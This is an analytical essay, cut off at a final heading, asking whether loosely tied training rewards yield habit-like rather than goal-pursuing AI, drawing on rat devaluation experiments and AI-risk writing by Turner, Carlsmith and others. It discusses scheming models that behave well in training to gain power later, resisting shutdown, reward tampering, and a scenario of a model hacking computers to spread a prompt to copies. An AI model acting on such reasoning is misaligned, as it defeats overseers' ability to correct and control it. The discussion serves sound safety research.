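# Does a loose link between action and reward in training produce habit-like AI instead of goal-pursuing AI?

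## Habits, goals and the link between action and reward

Psychologists distinguish two ways an animal can come to repeat an action that has earned it food. The action is goal-directed if the animal does it because it expects the food and currently wants it. The action is a habit if a familiar situation triggers it whether or not the animal still wants the food. Training seems to influence which of the two develops, and habits may form more readily when extra effort barely changes how much food the animal gets.

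Engineers train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems with rewards too, and the parallel suggests a hopeful argument about AI risk. Much of the worry about advanced systems is that a capable system that pursues goals may seek power, because money, access and influence help with almost any goal. But if training ties reward only loosely to what the system does, perhaps it produces a collection of habit-like routines instead of a goal that power would help achieve. Whether that follows depends a lot on what "habit", "goal" and "loosely" mean, and psychologists developed much of that vocabulary by studying rats pressing levers.

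### Two explanations for one lever press

A hungry rat in a small box with a lever that sometimes delivers a food pellet will soon press the lever steadily. An observer can tell very little about why from watching it press. The rat may have learned that pressing produces pellets, and press because it wants one. Or the pellets may have linked pressing to the sights and smells of the box, so that being in the box is now enough to make the rat press. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, attributes goal-directed behavior to an association between the response and its outcome, and habit to an association between the situation and the response.

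Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, define behaviour as goal-directed when the animal believes that the action causes the outcome and desires that outcome. Both conditions are needed, because a rat that wants pellets but doesn't know that the lever produces them has no reason to press it, and neither does a rat that knows this but is sick of pellets. The chapter *Actions and Habits* (2018) classifies behaviour that fails either condition as habit.

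The review *Hierarchical Action Control* calls an action goal-directed if its performance changes both when its causal link to the consequences changes and when the value of those consequences changes. Experimenters can use this definition without taking a view on a rat's beliefs or inner life, so it is easier to apply to a machine.

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that researchers can confirm goal-directed control by experiment but have no established test for habit itself, so they infer habit from the absence of goal-directed control. But an animal might fail to respond to a change either because it acts from habit or because it never noticed the change. Turner and Balleine therefore also want direct evidence that the situation controls the response. Bouton reports evidence of this kind, finding that habitual pressing weakens when the rat moves to a different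 box.

### The devaluation test

The standard way to tell the two apart is to spoil the outcome while the lever is out of reach and then see whether the rat still presses. Perez and Dickinson illustrate it with an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of pellet, say sugar. Grain pellets also arrive, free, whatever the rat does. (For other rats the two foods swap places.)
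2. The experimenters take the lever away. They let the rat eat one of the two kinds of pellet and then make it ill, until it refuses that kind when they offer it. Some rats come to loathe the pellet they had worked for, and others the free one.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it now delivers nothing. The experimenters count the presses.

All the rats had been ill and now found one kind of pellet disgusting. The groups differed only in whether that was the pellet they had earned by pressing the lever or the one they had received free. Rats that had turned against the earned pellet pressed less than rats that had turned against the free one. To do this, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing the lever produces sugar pellets and that sugar pellets are now disgusting. A habitual rat doesn't combine them. As Bouton notes, it keeps pressing for a pellet it would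 reject if offered.

Step 3 withholds the sugar pellets so that any difference between the groups has to reflect what the rats already knew. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat would press it, find the pellet revolting and learn during the test to press less, so even a pure habit could fade.

However, withholding reward, which psychologists call extinction, lowers pressing by itself, because the animal learns that the lever has stopped working. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023) devalued a reward for mice by satiation instead of illness. A mouse had an hour of free access to either the sugar solution it had worked for or ordinary chow, then ten minutes with a lever that gave no reward. Each mouse did both versions on successive days. Its score was its pressing rate after chow divided by the sum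 of its two rates, so a mouse that pressed equally in both sessions would score 0.5 and one that didn't press at all after the sugar would score 1. Session order explained the drop in pressing better than what the mouse had just eaten. A fall in responding is therefore weak evidence of a goal unless the experimenter has a comparison that separates the effect of devaluing the reward from the effect of withholding it.

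### Contingency and contiguity

Devaluation probes the desire. To probe the belief, experimenters leave the food as attractive as ever and cut its connection to the lever. The quantity they manipulate is the action-reward contingency, which in its simplest form is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose each press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet and nothing else produces one, so the contingency is 0.05. Then suppose the rat also has a 5% chance of getting a free pellet at the end of every second in which it does not press. Each press is still as likely to produce a pellet as before, but the contingency drops to zero because the rat does just as well by not pressing. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1980 experiment by Hammond along these lines, in which rats that had been pressing did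 not keep it up.

They also see a problem with it, because free pellets mean more food overall and a rat busy eating has less time to press. Balleine and Dickinson dealt with this in 1998 by varying the kind of free food, using the 5% figures above. Rats pressed faster when the free food differed from what the lever gave. In that condition, pressing still let the rat influence which food it got, whereas pressing gained it nothing when the foods matched. This procedure is known as contingency degradation, and the review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* treats sensitivity to it and sensitivity to devaluation as the two effects that define goal-directed behaviour.

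Contingency is easy to confuse with contiguity, which means closeness in time between an action and the reward that follows it. Free pellets destroy contingency but leave contiguity intact, since a press that produces a pellet still does so at once. If a lever reliably delivers a pellet a minute late, contingency remains but contiguity is lost. Perez and Dickinson cite a 2019 experiment by Urcelay and Jonkman in which a 20-second delay abolished rats' sensitivity to devaluation. The link between action and reward in training can therefore be loose in time even when reward depends entirely on the action, so anyone who calls the link "loose" should say whether they mean weak contingency or weak contiguity.

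### Ratio and interval schedules

Free pellets are an extreme case. Most research on habits makes a subtler change, to the schedule, which is the rule that determines which presses produce a pellet. On a random-ratio-20 schedule, every press has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a pellet. On a random-interval 60-second schedule, a pellet becomes available after an unpredictable wait averaging a minute and stays available until the next press. In *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, Baum (2025) gives hunting and gambling as everyday examples of ratio schedules, and waiting for an expected email as an example of an interval schedule. Hunting more brings more prey, but checking an inbox twice as often doesn't bring twice as much email.

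Baum also gives the formulas. Write $B$ for presses per minute and $R$ for rewards per minute. On the ratio schedule,

$$R = \frac{B}{20}$$

and on the interval schedule,

$$R = \frac{1}{t + a/B}$$

where $t$ is the average interval in minutes (here 1) and $a$ reflects how far the animal bunches its presses into bursts. For presses scattered at random, $a$ is 1. Putting in some pressing rates gives:

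| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, random ratio 20 | Pellets per minute, random interval 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 0.98 |

A rat that goes from 30 to 60 presses a minute on the ratio schedule doubles its reward, from 1.5 pellets a minute to 3. On the interval schedule, the same increase raises its reward from about 0.97 pellets a minute to about 0.98. Over an hour, the rat gets ninety extra pellets on the ratio schedule and roughly one on the interval schedule.

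The interval schedule is loose only for rats that already press at a fair rate. As the top of the table shows, a rat that stops pressing altogether gets nothing, and going from no presses to one press a minute brings ten times as much reward on the interval schedule as on the ratio schedule. Whether a training process has a loose contingency likewise depends on which behaviours one compares. A process might reward many styles of doing a task about equally but give no reward for leaving the task undone.

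Perez and Dickinson build a theory on this difference. They propose that goal-directed control grows with the correlation an animal experiences between how fast it acts and how often it is rewarded, and that habit grows when reward promptly follows the action. An animal that presses steadily on an interval schedule experiences little correlation but gets plenty of prompt reward. This would explain why, in several experiments, animals trained on interval schedules kept working for devalued food while animals trained on ratio schedules did not.

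### From pellets to training signals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which the system, or "agent", starts in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a chatbot, the state is roughly the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its response to a given input depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers that may run to many billions. During training, an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the weights. Policy-gradient methods, which are widely used, make actions more likely when they led to more reward than a baseline.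 The weights usually stay fixed during deployment, the period after training when people use the system.

Carvalho and colleagues divide the algorithms into two classes that closely resemble the psychologists' division. Model-based algorithms choose actions using an internal model of what leads to what. Model-free algorithms store the results of past experience, as a policy or as estimates of how much reward each action brings, and act on those. If an outcome loses its value, a model-based agent can change that one entry in its model and plan again, whereas a model-free agent needs fresh experience to correct all the stored estimates that depended on it. Psychologists use the devaluation test to detect the same difference. The labels describe algorithms, however, and a large network trained by a model-free method may still have learned something that works like an internal model.

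The word "reward" carries over less smoothly. A food pellet has three roles for the rat. It strengthens the pressing that came before it, it is the event the rat perceives when a press produces food, and it is the thing the rat wants. Because one object has all three roles, people can say "reward" without specifying which one they mean. The devaluation test separates these roles. Illness stops the rat from wanting the pellet, and a lever that no longer delivers food prevents further strengthening, but the rat still remembers what pressing used to produce.

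In machine training the roles are separate from the start. Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and an automatic check assigns 1 to a program that passes a set of tests and 0 to one that fails. The 1 or 0 does the strengthening. It feeds into the weight update, and the model need never receive it as input. The outcome is a program that passes. What the model wants, if the word applies at all, would be whatever it has come to represent as its aim, which might be passing the tests, giving the user working software, or getting approval from whoever is checking. As long as these aims coincide throughout training, the rewards fit all of them equally well, and they also fit a model that represents no aim.

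The standard mathematics tends to obscure this. In a slide presentation, de Font Reaulx observes that reward in the usual formalism both teaches the agent and is the agent's target, and proposes treating rewards only as evidence about some underlying value. In one slide, a person who wants a donut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. The person has made an inference without receiving any new reward.

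The AI researcher Alex Turner made a related point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. On Turner's account, rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens the computations that led it to recognise trash, look for it and put it away, but does not make the system want reward. Turner also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Even if that prediction is wrong for some systems, being trained by reward is still different from aiming at it, and the fact that rewards trained a system is not enough to show that it aims at reward.

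This makes a devaluation test harder to run on an AI. Experimenters know which outcome to devalue for the rat, since a hungry animal that works for sugar pellets presumably wants sugar pellets. With the software-writing model, they would have to guess. If they told it that the user no longer needed the program and it carried on writing, that could be habit. But a model that aimed to pass the tests would also carry on, because the outcome it was pursuing would not have lost its value.

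## The optimistic argument, step by step

The hopeful argument begins with rats and ends with a claim about which AI systems are dangerous. Getting from one to the other takes five premises, and a different finding would break each of them:

1. In animals, a loose contingency between action and reward makes behaviour insensitive to outcomes. This fails if animals on interval schedules often stay goal-directed, or if they form habits for some other reason, such as long practice.
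2. Much AI training has a loose contingency. This fails if reward in the most important kinds of training depends heavily on what the system does.
3. Loose contingency has the same effect on neural networks as on animals. This fails if learning algorithms respond to it differently, perhaps by learning very little, or if networks have nothing that works like an animal's habit system.
4. A policy that is insensitive to outcomes does not reason from goals to means. This fails if a model can ignore a change in one outcome while planning competently for another.
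5. Power-seeking is a danger mainly in systems that reason from goals to means. This fails if a system can pick up power-seeking as a routine.

If all five hold, much AI training produces systems that are unlikely to seek power. If the rat evidence proved wrong, networks might still be habit-like, but there would be one less reason to expect it. But if a system that is insensitive to one outcome can still plan for another, the argument fails even if the rat evidence is good. The word "much" is also a weak point, because companies usually train a model in several stages, and a goal the model learned in a stage with tight contingency could survive the loose ones.

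### Where the parts come from

No one seems to have argued from ratio and interval schedules to a conclusion about AI risk, so the five-step version is a reconstruction. Its claim about animals relies on psychologists such as Perez and Dickinson. The closest thing in AI writing to the claim that networks learn as animals do is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reinforcement forms "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, a friend's smile triggers reward in the brain and strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

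*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, uses the phrase "reinforcement schedule" to mean the pairing of world states with reinforcement events, or what earns reward, rather than the difference between ratio and interval schedules. The simplest shards in the overview look like habits. For example, a baby might have a circuit that makes it reach for a bright red disk because red disks have turned out to be lollipops. However, the overview predicts that shards will join into larger ones that plan and bargain with each other. Someone might turn down a prestigious law school because they fear it would make them more selfish, which takes a good deal of foresight. So even if a network starts out as a bundle of habits, shard theory gives little reason to think a capable one will stay that way.

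A commenter on *shard theory is it true for humans* comes closest to the phrase "habit-like AI", describing reinforcement-learning systems as collections of learned habits. But the commenter denies that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) will be only that, arguing that developers will build in something more sophisticated.

Other comparisons between animals and AI have different purposes. *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's successes to the simple associative processes found in pigeons. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a devaluation test for AI agents as a way to study psychiatric patients. Neither point is evidence about whether loose contingency would make a network's behaviour habitual.

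### Being shaped by reward without wanting it

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* might seem to supply the argument's missing step. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner doesn't expect it to try to press the button, because training has strengthened its decisions about trash but none about buttons. Pressing the button would only make the robot more likely to press it again, and wouldn't put any trash away.

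Turner argues that training favours any aim that reliably goes along with reward just as much as it favours wanting reward itself. This is a response to the objection that training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it should favour a system that wants reward. Turner's example is evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about passing on genes.

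Turner states some of the essay's limits. A 2023 note restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner also grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and admits not having analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text. This last gap is large, because today's chatbots are trained this way.

In a later reassessment, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, drops the argument that a system early in reinforcement learning wouldn't know about reward, so training could hardly strengthen thoughts about it. Language models have already read about reward before that stage begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself turn a system into a reward optimizer. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in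 which a model modified its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had little interest in tampering. It is weaker evidence about whether the model wanted reward, because a model could also pursue reward by doing the task well, and Turner acknowledges that different motives can produce identical behaviour.

Even if Turner is entirely right, it doesn't follow that the robot acts from habit. His claim is about what a trained system aims at, while the habit argument works only if the system has no aim that it plans towards. If someone moves the trash can, a robot with nothing but a fixed routine takes the trash to the old spot. A robot that wants the room clean looks for the can, and it has a reason to resist if someone tries to switch it off halfway through. Neither robot wants reward. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Pope says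 an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop anyone using it to change the AI's values. He calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

There may be no sharp line between having a goal and having habits. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system keeps its goal separate from the machinery for pursuing it, such as knowledge of the world and an ability to plan, so the same machinery could serve a different goal. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to separate the system's goals from its beliefs and skills.

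People seem to be somewhere between habit-like and goal-pursuing. Carlsmith describes walking past a jar of cookies and grabbing one without deciding to. But people can also hear a description of an unfamiliar task, work out how to do it, and often manage a decent first attempt.

Carlsmith also borrows the word "sphex-ish", from a genus of wasp reputed to follow rigid routines, to describe behaviour that looks purposeful but stops serving its supposed goal when circumstances change a little. Proponents of the habit argument hope for something close to this. Carlsmith expects AI systems of roughly human ability to remain sphex-ish to some extent, because heuristics are fast and work well in familiar conditions. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same rules might fail for cryptocurrency. Pressure to cope with many different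 environments favours explicit reasoning instead. This matters for the five-step argument because it covers how tightly training ties reward to action, but not how varied the training is.

Carlsmith does not think that messiness makes a system safe, and again uses people as the example. A politician may be driven by a jumble of vanity, loyalty and principle and still spend thirty years acquiring power. A system with messy goals still pursues them, so it lacks the insensitivity that the habit argument needs. At the other end of the range, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for "motivations" as small as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one, with no coherent long-term goal behind them.

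If training did produce habits rather than goals, that would count more against scheming than against power-seeking in general. A scheming model behaves well during training because it calculates that this will help it, or other AIs, gain power later. Its good behaviour has to depend on that calculation, and it must be ready to stop behaving well when doing so would serve the plan. Carlsmith suggests that this may take cleaner goal-directedness than many tasks require. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly enough to win games, but it would need to be much more goal-directed to win them as part of a long-term plan for power. A chatbot that earns much of its reward through learned tastes and heuristics may not need such a plan either.

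### Why a planner would seek power

The opposing case starts from a system that cares about some long-range result and plans to bring it about. Suppose an AI wants above all to rid the world of malaria. Money would pay for research, and influence would help with governments. The AI can't fight malaria if someone switches it off, and it will stop trying if someone retrains it to care about something else. So it has a reason to gain resources, keep running and protect its goal. The same reasons apply to almost any other long-range goal, even a pointless one like making paperclips. This is called the instrumental-convergence argument because very different final goals converge on similar means.

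In a later essay on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith observes that the classic argument for an AI takeover applies about equally to an AI with perfect long-term values. By that argument, such an AI would also take over, and then do good things with the world.

Having a reason to seek power is not the same as seeking it, though. Carlsmith describes four features of a system's motives that matter here, and one can combine them in a rough inequality. The system makes a bid for power if

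$$pA + (1-p)F - I > S$$

where $p$ is the chance that the bid succeeds, $A$ is how much the system values success, $F$ is the value it puts on a failed attempt, $I$ is its aversion to the act itself, and $S$ is the value of the best option that involves no misbehaviour. With $p = 0.5$, $A = 100$, $F = 0$ and $S = 40$, a system with no scruples makes the bid, since 50 is more than 40. Give it an aversion of 20 and it doesn't, since 30 is less than 40.

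Carlsmith's own hope rests mostly on that aversion. An AI might have strange motives and plan well, but still reject options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Unlike the habit argument, this hope doesn't require the AI to be bad at connecting means with ends. But Carlsmith acknowledges the danger that an AI with some long-term aims could find the closest alternative that its aversion doesn't rule out.

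A model could also seek power without planning to. In some incidents, models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, and Carlsmith mentions as one possible explanation that they had acquired a drive towards power or survival for its own sake. If gaining access to more systems often led to reward during training, a model might do so out of something like habit. That would cast doubt on the premise that only planners are dangerous.

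Proponents of the opposing case also have to explain why training would produce long-range planners. Part of the answer is that companies want AI that can handle unfamiliar tasks and get around obstacles, and reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it suits that well. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (RL is reinforcement learning) adds that training tends to create systems that get high scores, and that a system would score higher on almost any measure if it acquired resources by whatever means it could get away with.

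*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, sets out two more detailed versions of the takeover argument. Ajeya Cotra argues that human raters have predictable biases, so a model that works out what they will reward can earn more reward than one that does what they intended. It may come to want reward itself, and taking over would secure the supply. Evan Hubinger argues that once a model understands its training, a small, simple change is enough to turn the rough guides it has been following into long-term goals. Almost any such goal would then give it a reason to behave well until training ends, and there are far more ways to have some long-term goal than to have exactly the goal its developers intended.

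The link between action and reward matters most for the versions of the argument that are about scores. A model that plans outscores one that acts from habit only if better plans earn more reward. If the link is loose, training would do little to favour planning, but it would also do little to remove an ability to plan that the model had already learned from human writing.

### The doubts in *Two Tales of AI Takeover*

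The sceptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* agrees that future AI systems will have goals in an everyday sense, which it illustrates with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. Suppose the rat now starts six steps from the lever. If it walks three steps and paws the air, it was repeating movements, but if it walks all six and presses the lever, it makes sense to treat it as having a goal. The essay predicts that AI systems will resemble the rat that walks six steps, because developers train them to overcome obstacles.

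According to the essay, assistants probably won't carry one goal from task to task. Both takeover stories require a model whose preferences stay the same across contexts and reach beyond the current training attempt, and the model must choose its actions to satisfy those preferences. An assistant might plan carefully to get someone to a meeting next Thursday, then plan just as carefully to answer a research question for someone else, pursuing each goal because it was prompted to. The essay argues that the number of possible long-term goals proves nothing without some independent reason to think the assistant has one. An action can also be useful for reaching a goal without being the best choice. A person who wants money has some incentive to rob a poorly guarded bank, but most people have other values that rule it out.

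This seems to me a better reason for optimism than habit, since it doesn't depend on capable systems being inflexible, but it is incomplete. Goals that last only as long as a prompt are not very reassuring if the model can keep the prompt going. A commenter on the essay replied that a single copy of a model might receive a prompt that happens to give it a dangerous goal, hack into some computers and pass the same prompt to many more copies.

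The rat example also counts against the premise that an outcome-insensitive system doesn't reason from goals to means. A rat that pressed the lever out of habit and no longer wanted the pellets might still walk six steps to reach it. The rat would be insensitive to the value of the food but flexible about how it reached the lever. Similarly, a model that kept writing software after its user lost interest could still fix each error and find a way around each obstacle. If it lacked a permission it needed, it might look for a way to get it.

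## How well the animal evidence supports the first step

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that a loose contingency makes animals insensitive to outcomes. Psychologists came to this idea partly through conflicting results from devaluation tests on rats. In several tests between 1974 and 1980, the rats always kept pressing for the spoiled food. Adams and Dickinson got the opposite result in 1981, in the experiment with sugar and grain pellets. Perez and Dickinson point to the training schedule. The earlier researchers had all used interval schedules, while Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule.

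### The 1983 experiment

Ratio and interval schedules can differ in how much food a rat gets as well as in contingency, and the amount of food might affect what the rat learns. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams dealt with this in 1983 by yoking, which means using one rat's results to set another rat's schedule. They made two comparisons:

- Some rats worked on an interval schedule. The experimenters gave other rats a ratio schedule on which each press had the same chance of producing a pellet.
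- Some rats worked on a ratio schedule. The experimenters gave other rats an interval schedule that delivered pellets at the same rate per minute.

The experimenters then devalued the pellets and tested the rats without reward. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones.

The experimenters needed two comparisons because interval-trained rats press more slowly. Suppose both groups get two pellets a minute, but the ratio-trained rats press 40 times a minute and the interval-trained rats 20 times. The interval-trained rats then earn a pellet for every 10 presses, and the ratio-trained rats one for every 20. When the experimenters matched pellets per minute, the ratio-trained rats were goal-directed even though each of their presses was less likely to earn a pellet. This result is hard to explain with any theory in which goal-directed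 control depends mainly on how likely an action is to bring reward. Perez and Dickinson think standard model-based reinforcement learning has this problem.

Several laboratories have since replicated the difference between the schedules. There is a parallel in people. Perez and Dickinson describe a 2001 experiment by Reed in which participants pressed a space bar in a make-believe investment task. Those on ratio schedules judged the space bar more effective at producing the outcome than those on matched interval schedules did.

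A solid result supports the first step, but it doesn't show which feature of interval schedules produces the habit. One candidate is the weak link between action and reward. Another is that these schedules reward pausing, since the longer a rat waits, the more likely a pellet has become available.

Perez and Dickinson doubt that pausing is the cause, because of a 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson. Rats had two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. Both schedules rewarded pausing, yet the rats pressed less for whichever food the experimenters had devalued, even when only one lever was present at the test. Other rats had a single lever on the same schedule and received the second food free. They pressed just as much whichever food the experimenters had devalued. An interval schedule therefore doesn't reliably produce habit if the animal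 can earn a different reward through another action.

### How the correlation theory works

Perez and Dickinson turn their idea that goal-directed control depends on an experienced correlation into a model with five steps:

1. The animal remembers the recent past as a series of short windows, with the number of presses and pellets in each. The simulations use 20 windows of 20 seconds.
2. It computes the correlation between the two sets of numbers. If $b$ is the number of presses in a window and $o$ the number of pellets, the correlation is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

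$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(b,o)}{s_b\,s_o}$$

3. The strength of goal-directed control is a weighted average of the latest correlation and the average of earlier ones.
4. A separate habit system strengthens pressing when a pellet promptly follows it. In *A theory of actions and habits*, the published version of the model, this depends on prediction error, the gap between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal expected.
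5. The two strengths add up to the total tendency to press.

Suppose a rat presses a lever 10, 20, 30 and 40 times in four successive time windows. If every tenth press delivers a pellet, it gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets, and the correlation between presses and pellets is 1. On an interval schedule, it might get 3, 2, 2 and 3 pellets for the same presses, and the correlation is 0. Pressing is worthwhile in both cases, but only a rat in the first case has experienced that pressing more brings more pellets.

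The model also explains why long practice might produce habit. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, and if that rate never varies, it can't correlate with the number of pellets. Giving the rat a choice between two levers preserves the correlation, because each time the rat switches, its memory includes windows with no presses and no pellets for one of the levers. Delaying the pellets weakens the correlation, because a pellet then falls in a later window than the press that earned it.

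However, rats may not experience the correlations that the explanation depends on. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, trained 36 rats and matched reward rates between ratio and interval schedules. The rats experienced similar correlations on the different schedules, and these correlations approached zero as training went on. This doesn't refute the theory, because the experiment had no devaluation test and the model gives some weight to correlations from early in training. But a rat that presses steadily on a ratio schedule won't necessarily notice a strong correlation, even though the schedule makes one possible.

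### Changing the correlation directly

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. They trained rats on random-interval schedules and varied how strongly the rate of pressing correlated with the rate of reward. The rats were sensitive to devaluation whether the correlation was strong or weak. When Garr and colleagues repeated the comparison on interval schedules that delivered food less often, the rats seemed habitual with either correlation.

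The deciding factor seemed to be how often food came, and a third experiment confirmed this. In that experiment, the rats were also goal-directed after extensive training on these schedules, which fits badly with the usual view that practice produces habits. In a fourth experiment, rats became goal-directed sooner when the interval was fixed than when it was random, but with enough training they became goal-directed on the random schedule too.

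A follow-up on ratio schedules had a similar result. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control of lever pressing appeared to grow with training. Other laboratories do get habits from long practice. Bouton reports that rats pressing freely on an interval schedule can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. There seems to be no settled explanation for why the same kind of practice makes some rats more goal-directed and others more habitual.

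Garr and colleagues suggest contiguity as part of the answer. On a schedule that rarely delivers pellets, most presses come long before the next pellet, so a rat may take longer to learn that pressing produces pellets. A rat tested early would then show insensitivity because it hadn't yet learned the connection. In this proposal, prompt reward helps the rat learn what pressing produces, whereas in Perez and Dickinson's theory it helps build the habit.

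These experiments don't overturn the 1983 result, since all the rats in the 2019 study were on interval schedules. But they do undermine the explanation that the optimistic argument needs. If interval schedules produce habits through poor contiguity, the findings would be relevant to machine learning with delayed reward, but of little relevance to training in which acting differently barely changes the reward.

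### Richer schedules and more rewards

A more recent experiment found habitual behaviour where Garr and colleagues' results might suggest goal-directed behaviour. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, gave rats two levers that appeared one at a time. One produced food pellets and the other a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. For the "rich" group, a reward became available every 15 seconds on average. For the "lean" group, the average wait rose over the first few days to 90 seconds. After 15 sessions, the experimenters made one of the rewards repulsive to each rat.

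The lean group pressed less for the food they now disliked, but the rich group showed no reliable difference between the levers. The rich group had also earned about three times as many rewards in the same time, so the habit might have come from the number of rewards instead of how quickly they arrived. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues therefore swapped the totals by shortening the rich group's turns at each lever to about a minute and lengthening the lean group's to about 24 minutes.

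| Experiment | Average wait for a reward | Rewards during training | Pressed less for the devalued food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | about 1,400 | No |
| 1 | 90 seconds | about 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | about 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 seconds | about 1,400 | Yes |

Neither frequent reward nor a large number of rewards produced habit by itself, and only the group with both looked habitual. This is fairly weak evidence for an interaction, because each group had 12 rats and, in the first experiment, the direct comparison between the groups' devaluation effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Still, three of the four groups trained on interval schedules stayed goal-directed, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that interval schedules produce habits.

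The result is also the opposite of what the optimistic argument predicts. By Baum's formula, a rat that goes from 30 to 60 presses a minute gains about 0.22 rewards a minute on the 15-second schedule and about 0.007 on the 90-second schedule. By that measure, the 90-second schedule has the looser link between action and reward, yet the rats on that schedule were the ones that stayed sensitive to the outcome in both experiments.

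Hu and colleagues think their results may not conflict with those of Garr and colleagues. In Garr's study, rats with an average wait of 15 seconds were goal-directed after moderate training, while rats with a 45-second wait became goal-directed only after much more. The rats in the 2025 study earned more rewards in total, so even the group rewarded less often may have had time to learn what the levers did. They also had two levers, which seems to protect goal-directed control. Hu and colleagues propose that frequent reward speeds up both goal-directed and habit learning, with goal-directed control appearing early and habit overtaking it later.

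Their third experiment gives this some support. Each rat had two levers that produced the same food, one on the 15-second schedule and the other on the 90-second schedule. Devaluation reduced pressing on both. Compared with rats that still liked the food, the reduction was larger on the 15-second lever, but the rats that disliked the food also kept up more of their old pressing there. Both results can hold if the strengths of habit and goal-pursuit add, as Perez and Dickinson propose, because one lever can then have more of each. Hu and colleagues call their interpretation speculative, and all their rats were male. But if they are right, evidence that training built a strong habit doesn't show that goal-pursuit is weak.

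### Predictable rewards and strong cues

Bouton's laboratory has found that habit also depends partly on whether the animal can be sure that a reward is coming. In experiments by Thrailkill and colleagues, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. Pellets became available at intervals averaging 30 seconds, so a rat could press through a whole tone and get nothing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats were still goal-directed.

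The experimenters then compared rats that could earn a pellet in every tone with rats that could earn one in only half the tones, keeping the number of rewarded presses equal. The first group formed a habit, and the second stayed goal-directed. Bouton's explanation is that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable, and behaviour that gets little attention becomes habit. Turner and Balleine found something similar with two levers, each with its own cue. Leaving a lever unrewarded on half of its cue's presentations, in just the last three training sessions, led to goal-directed control.

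The meaning of "loose" matters here, because rewarding good behaviour only some of the time loosens the link between action and reward in the ordinary sense, yet that kind of looseness prevented habits in these rats.

Habits can also form when action and reward are tightly linked. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele and colleagues trained rats on a ratio schedule, in which five lever presses earned a reward. For some rats, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial and withdrew when the reward came, and these rats developed habits. Ten other rats had the same schedule but a lever that was always present, and they were still goal-directed after 43 sessions. The lever's arrival seems to have been a strong enough cue to trigger the routine. Bouton's group found that with this cue, habits formed even when reward was unpredictable,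 so uncertainty doesn't always prevent them.

So the contingency between action and reward, which the optimistic argument relies on, isn't enough to predict whether an animal will act from habit. One would also want to know how soon rewards follow actions, how many rewards the animal has had, whether it has alternatives, and what cue starts the behaviour.

### Five failures with people

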